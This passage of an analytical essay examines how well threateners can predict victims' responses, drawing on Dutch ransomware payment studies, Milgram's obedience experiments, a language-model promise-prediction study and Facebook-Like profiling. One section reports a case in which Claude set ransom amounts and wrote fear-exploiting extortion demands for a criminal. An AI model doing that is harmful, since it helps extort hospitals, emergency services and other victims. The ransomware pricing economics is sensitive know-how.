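Small firms are missing from almost all ransomware data. NCSC estimates that police and response firms see about 40% of attacks on larger Dutch organisations but only 10–15% of those on smaller ones. A survey can reach victims who told nobody. Matthijsse, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt surveyed Dutch citizens, freelancers and small businesses for *Slachtofferschap van ransomware in Nederland*. They found that only 4.1% of victims in one group and 7.6% in another had paid.

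If paying victims avoid the police, the response firm's clients who reported to the Dutch police should have paid less often than its other clients. About half of each group paid (18 of the 34 who reported and 32 of the other 62). This evidence is weak because many of the 62 were abroad and may have reported to their own police. Still, it suggests that the gap between 21% and 52% has more to do with who hires a response firm than with who calls the police.

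A forecaster could therefore defend a base rate of 5% or of 50%, depending on which victims seem comparable.

### What distinguished the victims who paid

In the first study, one researcher read the police reports and recorded signs of the attackers' effort, such as whether they had stolen data or written a note for that particular victim. The researcher also recorded the date, the season and details about the victim, including its revenue, sector, insurance and backups. The files had large gaps, which the team had to fill with statistical estimates. For example, 65% of the files did not show whether the attackers had stolen data.

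The attackers demanded more from victims with higher revenue or insurance, and from those whose data they had stolen. Whether a victim paid depended on the final demand, the length of the negotiation, the pressure the attackers applied and, most important for a defender, the state of the backups. Payment had no clear connection with the victim's revenue or sector. *Ransomware Economics* found the same pattern for backups in its larger sample.

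| State of the victim's backups | Paid, police cases only | Paid, police and response-firm cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 27% |
| Had backups, could not restore them | 48% | 58% |
| Restored part of the data | 16% | 28% |
| Restored everything | 6% | 11% |

Victims whose backups had failed paid about twice as often as those who had never had any. Meurs and colleagues suggest that businesses with valuable data are more likely to make backups.

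They then analysed 382 of the attacks with a hurdle model, which treats payment as two decisions, first whether to pay and then how much. Different factors mattered for each decision.

Two things strongly predicted whether a victim would pay. Full backups cut the odds of paying about 27-fold compared with no backups, and victims who had hired the response firm had about 24 times the odds of those known only to the police. Insurance seemed to matter in the raw figures, where 44% of insured victims paid against 24% of the uninsured. So did stolen data, with 40% against 25%. But neither made a statistically detectable difference to the decision once the model took account of the other facts. (The first study did find that stolen data predicted payment, but it lacked that information for most of its cases. The later one lacked it for 13%.)

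Among victims who paid, those with insurance paid 2.7 times as much as those without, and those whose data the attackers had stolen paid 4.4 times as much as the rest. (The paper's abstract gives 5.5 for stolen data, but the model's coefficient corresponds to 4.4.) Victims with higher revenue also paid more.

### How much these facts explain

Neither study reports how much of the variation in who paid is explained by the facts it recorded, but this can be calculated for backups from the published counts. Of the 391 victims whose backup status and payment decision are both known, 110 paid. Sorting them into the four groups in the table explains about 13% of the variance in who paid, equivalent to a correlation of 0.37.

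That is a respectable result for a single fact by the standards of psychological prediction, but it improves accuracy only slightly. Predicting "pay" for the victims whose backups failed and "refuse" for everyone else would be correct for 293 of the 391 victims, or 75%. Predicting "refuse" for all of them would be correct for 72%.

Including whether the victim hired a response firm makes the forecasts much sharper. For an uninsured company with revenue of about €7 million, attacked in 2022 by a gang that stole no data, the model's coefficients give about a 1% chance of paying if it had full backups and no response firm, and 89% if it had no backups and hired one. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because they come from the same cases used to fit it. The attackers also can't know in advance whether a victim will hire a response firm, and some victims may hire one because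 they are already thinking of paying.

All these facts describe the victim's situation. The researchers didn't measure how anxious, stubborn or principled the managers were, so the studies can't show whether character matters. Character may explain some of the remaining variation, along with the managers' beliefs and noise. But someone trying to predict a company's response would do better to start by checking its backups than by giving its chief executive a personality test.

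Attackers also change this situation by looking for backups and deleting them, as Meurs and colleagues note. This makes payment more likely without requiring the attackers to predict anything about the victim.

### Whether the criminals keep their word

Saddam had reason to doubt that yielding would make him safe, and ransomware victims have similar reason to doubt that paying will restore their data. Matthijsse and colleagues found that trust in getting access back was among the main reasons victims gave for paying, and lack of that trust was among the main reasons for refusing. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020), a game-theoretic analysis, explains that there are different types of attacker and that the victim can't tell from the ransom demand which type it faces.

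Ransomware gangs have a reason to unlock files once they're paid, since future victims won't pay for keys that don't work. One gang offered technical support. *Ransomware* (2022), a paper on attacks against Windows networks, reports that 98% of the companies that paid in late 2019 received a working decryption tool.

A promise to delete stolen data is different because the victim can't check it. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid. According to Coveware, many advisers had recommended paying because they assumed LockBit's financial interests would keep it honest. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 22% of British organisations that paid faced further extortion.

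This may help explain why victims pay less often when the attackers have only stolen data. Coveware thinks victims are now more aware of what can go wrong after they pay. If so, the news about LockBit lowered the chance of payment for many victims at once, and a forecaster with a detailed 2023 file on one company would have missed that change.

*Ransomware Economics* lists the attacker's reputation among the factors its model omits. Asking people in advance how they would respond to an attack would not necessarily fill that gap. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, which describes the wider project behind the Dutch survey, compared 1,044 victims with 6,583 people who only imagined an attack. Those who imagined an attack were more willing to negotiate than the victims had been. Most of them also said they would contact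 the police, but fewer than one in three victims had done so.

### Why a low payment rate is enough

A gang loses little when a victim refuses to pay, mainly the time spent negotiating. Leaving files locked takes no work, and publishing stolen ones takes little. In *Ransomware Economics*, victims who negotiated did so for 111 hours on average, and the median payment was €35,000. If an hour is worth €20 to the gang, a refusal costs it about €2,200, so it breaks even if the chance of payment is only about 6%. Even the 15% payment rate in Coveware's latest figures is well above that.

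The gang also has to pay for the attack, but it can spread this cost over many victims. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes a 2021 campaign in which the CL0P gang stole data from more than 100 organisations through one software flaw. CL0P reportedly paid a few hundred thousand dollars for the means to exploit it. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of the victims paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions, in which case one average payment would have covered the purchase.

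Information about a victim is more useful to a ransomware gang for setting the price than for predicting whether that victim will pay, which the gang seldom needs to know. Suppose three companies would pay at most €20,000, €50,000 and €100,000. If the gang demands the same sum from all three, the most it can collect is €100,000, either from two companies at €50,000 or from one at €100,000. If it knows each company's limit, it can demand that amount from each and collect €170,000.

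Gangs already do something like this. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Their estimates are far from exact, since 51% of the organisations that paid gave less than the original demand. But asking for too much does a gang little harm, because it can lower the demand later. A government that has set a public deadline for war has much less room to adjust.

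Nobody can directly observe the most a ransomware victim would pay. Meurs and colleagues estimated that around 35% of victims would pay €100,000, but they had to assume that victims who paid would not have paid more and that those who refused would have paid a slightly lower demand.

### Demands chosen by an AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude, the company's language model, in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. Claude analysed the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, mostly between $75,000 and $500,000, and wrote demands that played on each victim's fears, such as regulatory penalties. Anthropic banned the accounts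 involved.

This is profiling done to make a threat, and it uses far better information than a gang gets by looking up a company's revenue. Anthropic's simulated example of one of the AI's plans includes a place for the estimated probability that extortion will succeed. But the report has no information on whether any victim paid, so we can't tell whether such estimates were accurate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further cases up to August 2026, including data theft by people Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for threatening to leak data unless victims pay. Anthropic judges what AI added by the speed, scale and depth of the operations. In these extortion cases, it reports faster and wider theft but does not report a rise in the share of victims who paid. The Dutch public prosecution service, OM (2026), also says AI is increasing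 the pace and scale of cybercrime.

*Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a steep rise in ransom demands on large companies, though demands can differ from payments. The average payment recorded by Coveware rose 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to about $1.9 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. Coveware attributes the rise in the average to a handful of very large payments, driven mainly by a gang that steals sensitive records from law firms. It says the gang gets in through phone calls and visits by people posing as technical support, and doesn't mention AI-written demands.

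There is no public evidence that letting an AI choose the demands has made victims more likely to pay or made them pay more. Payment rates in Coveware's cases fell while criminals were adopting AI, but they might have fallen further without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare AI-tailored demands with ordinary ones made to similar victims, and know who paid.

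## People under pressure in the laboratory: what was forecast, what they said and what they did

Laboratory researchers can measure people's character, which the ransomware studies did not do for the managers who decided whether to pay. They can also put many people in the same situation and then change one feature of it. They can't ethically threaten anyone with serious harm, so they use milder kinds of pressure. The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments in 1961 and 1962, using commands as the pressure. The commands were not threats, because a participant who refused lost nothing, not even the fee. The experiments are useful here because Milgram also asked people to forecast what the participants would do.

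### Milgram's experiment and the forecasts

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version. Forty men from around New Haven volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man acted as a teacher and tested a "learner", an accountant trained for the part, who sat strapped to a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real 45-volt shock beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

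Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students and asked how many people in 100 would continue to 450 volts. Their average answer was 1.2, and the highest was 3. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300.

Psychiatrists did no better when they considered a version in which the learner cries out and, at 150 volts, demands to be released. They expected most people to stop by then and about one in a thousand to reach 450 volts. But 25 of the 40 participants (62.5%) did. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) describes this as 500 times the psychiatrists' figure. Milgram also asked 110 people what they themselves would do, and all of them expected to disobey at some point.

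The psychiatrists got the base rate wrong. They were not judging any particular person, so the mistake had nothing to do with telling people apart. An error that large would make forecasts from even a good profile badly wrong. The profile in the earlier example flags 80% of the people who will yield and 20% of those who won't. A forecaster who started from the psychiatrists' estimate of one in a thousand would give a flagged man a 0.4% chance of going to 450 volts, when the true rate puts it at 87%.

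Milgram's explanation was that people expect behaviour to come from character unless someone uses force, and so pay too little attention to the situation. He acknowledged that a written description might not have conveyed what the experiment was like. But people who watched sessions through a one-way mirror also underestimated how far the participants would go.

### How much the details mattered

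Milgram later ran more than twenty versions of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of them and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants went to 450 volts, though the rate varied widely between versions.

| What was different | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Participant heard the learner through the wall (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
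| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Participant chose the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

These counts show how accurate a forecaster could be knowing only the situation. A forecaster who predicted "refuse" for everybody would be right about 417 of the 740 people, or 56%. If they also knew which version each person was in, and predicted what most people in that version did, they would be right about 523, or 71%. The version explains about 23% of the variance in who obeyed, and the rest is variation among people who faced much the same situation.

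Knowing Milgram's results doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a new version of his experiment. Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012), in *The prescriptive power of the television host*, moved the experiment to a French television studio, where a host told members of the public to shock a fellow contestant in what they thought was the pilot of a game show, with no prize. In one version, a production assistant rushed on stage at 120 volts and demanded that they stop because the game was immoral. The researchers, who knew the earlier results well, expected this to produce disobedience, as the two rebellious teachers had for Milgram. But 74% of the participants in this version obeyed to the end, compared with 81% in the standard one, according to Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*. One assistant whom the host brushes aside may have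 less influence than two fellow participants who refuse.

Researchers disagree about the other replications. Beauvois and colleagues count more than 3,000 participants in 12 countries and say the results were the same every time, while Haslam and colleagues call the results mixed. Some researchers now run only part of the procedure. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger proposed stopping at 150 volts to spare participants the distress of going further. These partial replications can't show how many people would continue to 450 volts.

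### Whether the participants believed in the shocks

Milgram wrote that nearly all the participants thought the shocks were real. On average, they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14. Haslam and colleagues are less sure, pointing to signs that many participants were sceptical and to Milgram's own notes, which suggest that some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four set replies.

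If these criticisms are right, the psychiatrists were not given an entirely fair test. They were predicting how people would behave if they believed they were hurting someone, and some participants may have suspected a trick or come under more pressure than the description mentioned. But for the estimate of one in a thousand to be right, doubt would have to account for nearly all the obedience, which seems unlikely given how upset the participants were. Milgram saw men sweat, tremble and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and the obedient ones later reported slightly more tension than those who refused.

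### Who obeyed

Milgram was certain that obedience had "a complex personality basis" but admitted that he hadn't found it. Bègue and colleagues looked for it among the television contestants. Eight months after the show, interviewers telephoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll. In it, 66 of them rated themselves on 40 adjectives that measure the "Big Five", the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality.

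More conscientious and more agreeable people were generally willing to give stronger shocks, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.26 respectively. The correlations for the other three personality traits, extraversion, neuroticism and openness, were close to zero. People who placed themselves further to the political right also tended to give stronger shocks, with a correlation of 0.32.

Bègue and colleagues found that considerate, responsible people were more obedient when told to hurt a stranger. They had predicted this because such people try to do what others expect of them, though an intuitive profiler might well expect them to refuse. The evidence is limited. With only 66 people, the true correlation between conscientiousness and obedience could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.54, and taking part in the show might have changed how people described themselves. The researchers also cite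 another experiment on disobedience in which none of the standard personality measures predicted who would obey.

Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.34 would not improve a yes-or-no forecast here. About 77% of the contestants in the three versions that Bègue and colleagues used obeyed to the end, so predicting "obey" for everyone would be right about 77% of the time. A profile that had a correlation of 0.34 with obedience and predicted "obey" for 77% of people would be right about as often. It could still help someone pick out the few likely to refuse.

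Character can matter about as much as the situation. Bègue and colleagues note that the effects of Milgram's changes to the situation, expressed as correlations, are between 0.30 and 0.40, which is about as large as the correlation for conscientiousness.

### Taking money from someone who can destroy it

An economic game comes closer to a threat, because refusing costs the participant money. *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment* (Bosman and van Winden, 2002) uses one called the power-to-take game. Two players first earn money separately. One player, the taker, then announces what share of the other's earnings he will take. The other, the responder, can't stop him but can destroy any part of their own earnings before the taker collects.

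Suppose the responder has earned 15 guilders and the taker claims 70%. If the responder accepts, she keeps 4.50 and the taker gets 10.50. If she destroys all 15, neither gets any of it, but the taker keeps his own earnings. A responder who cared only about money would accept any demand below 100%.

The working-paper version, *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (2000), lists the choices of all 39 pairs of participants, who were nearly all students in Amsterdam. Eight responders destroyed money, seven of them all or nearly all of it. The table's last column, calculated from that list, gives the average share of the responder's earnings that takers ended up with.

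| Share demanded | Pairs | Responders who destroyed money | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65% | 14 | 0 | 32% |
| 65–67% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| 75% or more | 8 | 5 | 31% |

The size of the demand predicted well whether the responder would resist. Gender, field of study and experience of earlier experiments made no detectable difference, but with only eight resisters, Bosman and van Winden could easily have missed a moderate effect. They didn't test personality traits.

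Responders who destroyed money reported more irritation than the others, an average of 5.9 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, and more contempt. Among the 22 people who said what share they had expected to lose, only those who lost more than they expected destroyed anything. In the researchers' statistical model, destruction becomes more likely than not once the demand exceeds the expected share by about 20 percentage points. Responders gave these answers after their decision, so some may have described their feelings to fit what they had done.

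If the pattern is real, it creates a difficulty for anyone trying to predict a single responder. Bosman and van Winden think that the desire for money and the desire to punish compete, and that whichever is stronger decides the matter completely. When the two are nearly equal, a little more irritation can turn full acceptance into total destruction. A profile could describe the responder's temperament almost perfectly and still get the decision wrong. (The all-or-nothing pattern depends partly on the set-up. Responders often destroyed only part of the money when experimenters had given it to them instead of making them earn it.)

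Takers who asked for about two thirds met no resistance and collected more on average than those who asked for 70% or more. Six pairs are too few to establish the best demand, but asking for slightly less is simpler than profiling because the taker doesn't need to know as much about the responder.

### Imagined choices and real ones

Asking people how they would respond to pressure can produce misleading answers, as it did when Milgram asked 110 people about his experiment and when Dutch researchers asked people to imagine a ransomware attack.

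FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, measured the gap in an experiment at Cambridge. They gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Spending £1 would cancel a shock, and spending less would weaken it. At the end, a random draw could multiply whatever money was left by up to ten. The participants had met the volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves, and they watched the volunteer's hand react on what they thought was live video. (It was a recording.)

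Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, and only 7% said they would keep anything. The people who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. The researchers had also asked 88 other people to forecast the difference, and 74% wrongly expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

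Disbelief is again a possible explanation. The researchers excluded four people who had serious doubts about the shocks, and the results were much the same among the 15 most convinced participants.

The gap depended on how people imagined the choice. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues made the hypothetical version more realistic in steps, and people kept more money at each step. In the most realistic version, 15 people met the volunteer, felt the sample shock and made all 20 decisions, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. The amount they kept did not differ detectably from the amount kept in the real experiment. Lack of detail in the description therefore seems to have caused much of the error, and a forecaster might do better by taking people through a detailed rehearsal than by asking them a survey question.

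This experiment can't show whether the people who say they would be kindest really are, because different people made the real and hypothetical choices. If they are, a forecaster could correct everyone's answer by the same amount and still rank them properly. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer to testing this. Their participants first answered questions about "trolley" dilemmas, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Some later stood in front of two cages, one with a single mouse and the other with five, and were told that the five would get an electric shock unless they pressed a button to shock the one instead. No mouse received a shock.

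A participant's answers to the dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict how they felt about the decision, such as how much doubt they had. Different attitudes to killing people and shocking mice can't fully explain why the answers failed to predict the choice. Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes a further group of 83 people who only imagined the mice, and the same dilemmas did predict their choices. This group was also twice as likely not to press the button as the people who faced the cages.

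### Promises and language-model predictions

A system that reads a person's messages must also decide how much weight to give to what the person says they will do. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested eight language models on this in October 2026.

The records cover 42 students at a Chinese university, who each played six rounds of a game against each of five AI agents, for a total of 1,260 rounds. In every round, the student could talk with the agent before both sides secretly chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got none. If both defected, neither got any. A student could therefore gain by promising to cooperate and then breaking the promise. Two researchers labelled what the students said they would do, without seeing what they chose. The students' choices matched about three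 quarters of these statements.

The models then predicted each choice in the second to fifth games. They did fairly well using only the record of earlier choices. Given one round in which the student cooperated and one in which the student defected, they would rate cooperation as more likely in the cooperative round 80% of the time. Adding the conversations did not detectably improve the predictions.

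In the 646 rounds where a student had announced a choice, adding that round's conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when the student kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy across these rounds rose only from 73% to 74%. Students kept their word in 470 of the rounds, so believing every statement would have been right 73% of the time.

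The models erred most clearly when students said they would do something new, such as cooperate after defecting in every earlier round of that game. From the earlier choices alone, the models put the chance that the students would do what they had said at 13% on average. When the models also had the conversation, their average estimate rose to 69%. The students did what they had said 40% of the time, so their statements were informative, but the models gave them too much weight.

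The models also underestimated how much the students' behaviour depended on the other player. The researchers had given each agent a different personality, and students cooperated in 71% of rounds with the agreeable agent but only 55% with the extraverted one. The models predicted 65% and 63%. Students also cooperated more with an agent whose main trait they shared, but the models' predictions barely reflected this. Giving the models the students' personality scores removed only about a quarter of that error.

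Zhang and colleagues studied a small sample, and their result about new announcements comes from only 53 rounds played by 20 students. The students received about $10 each, in a game where breaking a promise had little consequence. The eight models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might do better. Zhang and colleagues mention work in which OpenAI's larger GPT-5 predicted choices in three one-off games more accurately than human forecasters did, though it was much worse at predicting defection than cooperation. Human observers also overestimated promises in earlier experiments.

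Much of the error disappeared when the researchers gave the models a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds of the game. The average prediction for new announcements fell from 69% to 40%, which was the true rate. Someone making a threat will seldom have such a list, because few people have announced how they would respond to a serious threat and then had to face one.

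## Profiles from existing records: Facebook likes and the Fragile Families Challenge

A threatener is more likely to have records that the target left behind for other reasons, such as purchases, social-media posts or answers to a survey. The threatener could use them to infer the target's personality and then predict how someone with that personality would respond to a threat. Or they could leave personality out and train a program on what people with similar records went on to do. Researchers have tried both methods on a large scale, but not to predict responses to threats.

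### Traits from Facebook likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analyzed Facebook Likes, the clicks people use to endorse a band, a product or a joke. At the time, Likes were public by default. The researchers had the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, most of whom had also taken a short personality test.

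The researchers began with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 possible Likes. A cell held a 1 if the person had clicked that Like and a 0 if not. Only about three in a thousand of the table's more than three billion cells held a 1. To shrink the table, the researchers used singular-value decomposition, which finds sets of columns that tend to go together. For example, someone who likes one heavy-metal band often likes several, so a single number can replace much of what dozens of columns record. This usually reduced each person's row to 100 numbers.

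A regression then learned how much weight to give each of the 100 numbers. The formula for age was

predicted age = constant + w₁ × C₁ + w₂ × C₂ + … + w₁₀₀ × C₁₀₀,

where the Cs are the person's numbers and the ws are the weights. For yes-or-no attributes, a similar formula gave a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on nine tenths of the people, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

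| What the model had to tell apart | Pairs it got right |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Gay and straight women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, cigarettes or drugs | 65–73% |
| Whether the user's parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 60% |

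These percentages are easy to misread. They describe a test in which the model gets two people, one from each group, and has to say which is which. Guessing would be right half the time. A model that gets 88% of such pairs right will not be right about 88% of the men it picks out as gay. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it could flag about 80% of gay men at the price of flagging 20% of straight men, the same rates as the profile in the earlier base-rate example. Since only 4.3% of the men in this sample were gay, only about 15% of the flagged men would be. (The mistakes matter too. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such a prediction could endanger someone even if it was wrong.)

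Most of the predictions did not depend on Likes that obviously revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular Likes, such as Britney Spears, that were each only slightly informative. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

Psychological traits were harder to predict than group membership. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with people's actual ages, but 0.43 with their test scores for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. For the other three personality traits and satisfaction with life, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.30.

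Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that Facebook Likes were nearly as informative about openness as the test itself, since people's openness scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.50. But the test was a weak standard, with just 20 questions for all five traits. A perfect predictor of the stable part of those scores would have reached a correlation of 0.71, the square root of 0.50.

Two years later Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer model's personality judgments with those of people who knew the participants. According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

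The comparison measured accuracy against participants' own questionnaire answers, so the computer was better at predicting how people describe themselves on five broad traits. A husband could predict his wife's answers less accurately than the computer and still know far better whether she would pay a blackmailer, because he knows what she is ashamed of and has seen her under pressure.

### Traits from ordinary writing

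The 2013 method had to be trained on both the Likes and the test scores of thousands of people before it could predict anyone's traits. A language model can rate someone's personality from their writing without any such training, an approach researchers call zero-shot.

Language models' personality ratings are about as accurate as those based on Facebook Likes. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models, rated people from their Facebook posts. The ratings correlated with the people's own scores at 0.29 to 0.33. Another experiment found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, and the model's stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether it was right. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of older methods that used social-media traces, with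 correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

The correlations vary with the kind of text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes a test in which they averaged about 0.45 when the model was conducting an assessment and were lowest when it was working as an assistant. Other researchers found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 using counselling sessions, and one experiment found almost no correlation except 0.25 for agreeableness.

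The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), which had language models rate people's personalities from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' ratings matched people's self-descriptions about as well as acquaintances' ratings usually do, or better. University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the ratings also predicted people's emotions, stress, social behaviour and whether they had a mental-health diagnosis. But *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that zero-shot ratings were the least accurate of those it compared, and that more customised models were more accurate.

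Someone with a target's emails can use an AI model to get a rough personality profile in seconds, without the target filling in a questionnaire. This makes profiling much easier than it was in 2013 but so far only a little more accurate, although most of the tests used models that are now old.

### Why a trait is not yet a decision

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality traits poorly predict what people do in a particular situation. In the research he reviewed, the correlation between a trait score and behaviour was rarely much above 0.3. The French television experiment found a similar correlation, 0.34, between conscientiousness and willingness to give shocks.

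Seymour Epstein and other psychologists replied that Mischel was asking traits to do the wrong job. A single act depends heavily on the occasion, but much of that influence cancels out when researchers average many acts. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with each of a person's acts, and any two of those acts correlate with each other at 0.16. The trait's correlation with the average of n acts is then

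0.3 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.16)).

The correlation between a trait and behavior is 0.3 for one act and 0.61 for ten, and it approaches 0.75 as the number of acts grows. A trait can therefore help an employer predict how often someone will be late over a year, even if it hardly helps predict whether they will be late on a particular day. Epstein's reply is correct, but it does not help someone making a threat, who needs to predict a single response to a single demand.

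A profile made from existing records has a further weakness, because it contains only an estimate of the trait. Suppose the estimate correlates with the trait at 0.4 and the trait correlates with yielding at 0.3. Someone whose estimate is one standard deviation above average will, on average, be 0.4 standard deviations above average on the trait, and therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations more inclined to yield than average. If the records contain no other information about the decision, the correlation between the profile and the decision is 0.12.

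When half of all targets yield, a correlation of 0.12 means about 56 correct guesses in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If only 30% yield and the profile is used to flag the 30% of targets most likely to, about 38% of those flagged will yield. A threatener who needs 50% to break even would lose money on them. The state of a company's backups would be a better predictor, since it alone had a correlation of 0.37 with paying a ransom.

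The correlation between a target's records and their decision could be higher than 0.12, because the records may contain information relevant to the decision that has nothing to do with broad traits. For example, the target may have liked a page that urges people never to pay scammers, or complained in an email about a relative who paid one. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 are mathematically compatible with a direct correlation anywhere between −0.75 and 0.99, so it makes more sense to measure the direct correlation than to multiply the other two.

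Kosinski and colleagues predicted smoking, drinking and drug use directly from Facebook Likes. Given one person who had the habit and one who did not, their model identified which was which about two thirds to three quarters of the time. To predict responses to threats the same way, someone would need the records of thousands of people who had received a threat, including how each of them responded.

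### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists have records of that size on ordinary family life. The Fragile Families study, now called the Future of Families study, follows children born in large American cities around 2000. Most were chosen because their parents were unmarried. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again as the child grew up, and later interviewed teachers and the children too. They also visited homes and tested the children's reading and vocabulary.

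By 2017 outside researchers could use the data up to age nine, but the answers from age 15 were not yet public. This allowed Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues to hold a competition to predict the age-15 outcomes, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave participants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. 160 teams submitted valid predictions for the rest.

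The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's eviction and material hardship, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training. The organisers scored predictions with a version of R², on which 0 means no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 means perfect. They reserved three eighths of the families for the final scoring, so nobody could tune a model to them.

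The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers compared the entries with a baseline that used only four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This simple model did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many other entries, so the remaining 12,938 variables added little to what the teams could predict.

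The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Every team was roughly right about most families but made large errors on the same few. For eviction, job loss and job training, those few were the families in which the event had happened. When an event is rare, giving every family a low probability earns a tolerable score, just as predicting "refuse" for everyone does when few people give in to a threat.

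The six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested 484 outcomes from the same study. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. A formula with one variable did almost as well, with a median difference in R² of 0.01.

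Some outcomes were fairly predictable, mainly those that change slowly or follow a known course. The scores were 0.62 for the teenager's height, 0.63 for whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other parent and 0.53 for household income. Even for these outcomes, complex models were largely unnecessary. A formula using only the child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted height as well as the best of the thousands of models.

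Cantrell and colleagues also tested the idea behind Epstein's reply to Mischel. Outcomes that combine several answers, such as a hardship score built from 11 questions, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest. The difference is small but in the direction Epstein would expect. Facts about parents were easier to predict (median 0.11) than facts about teenagers (median 0.02), which suggests that results for 15-year-olds may understate how predictable adults are.

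They did not test the newest methods, including models pretrained on many different data tables. Those might do better, but the 160 teams had already tried a wide range of techniques, and none did much better than the others.

### What the interviews found

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, so that the questions would not lead people towards an explanation.

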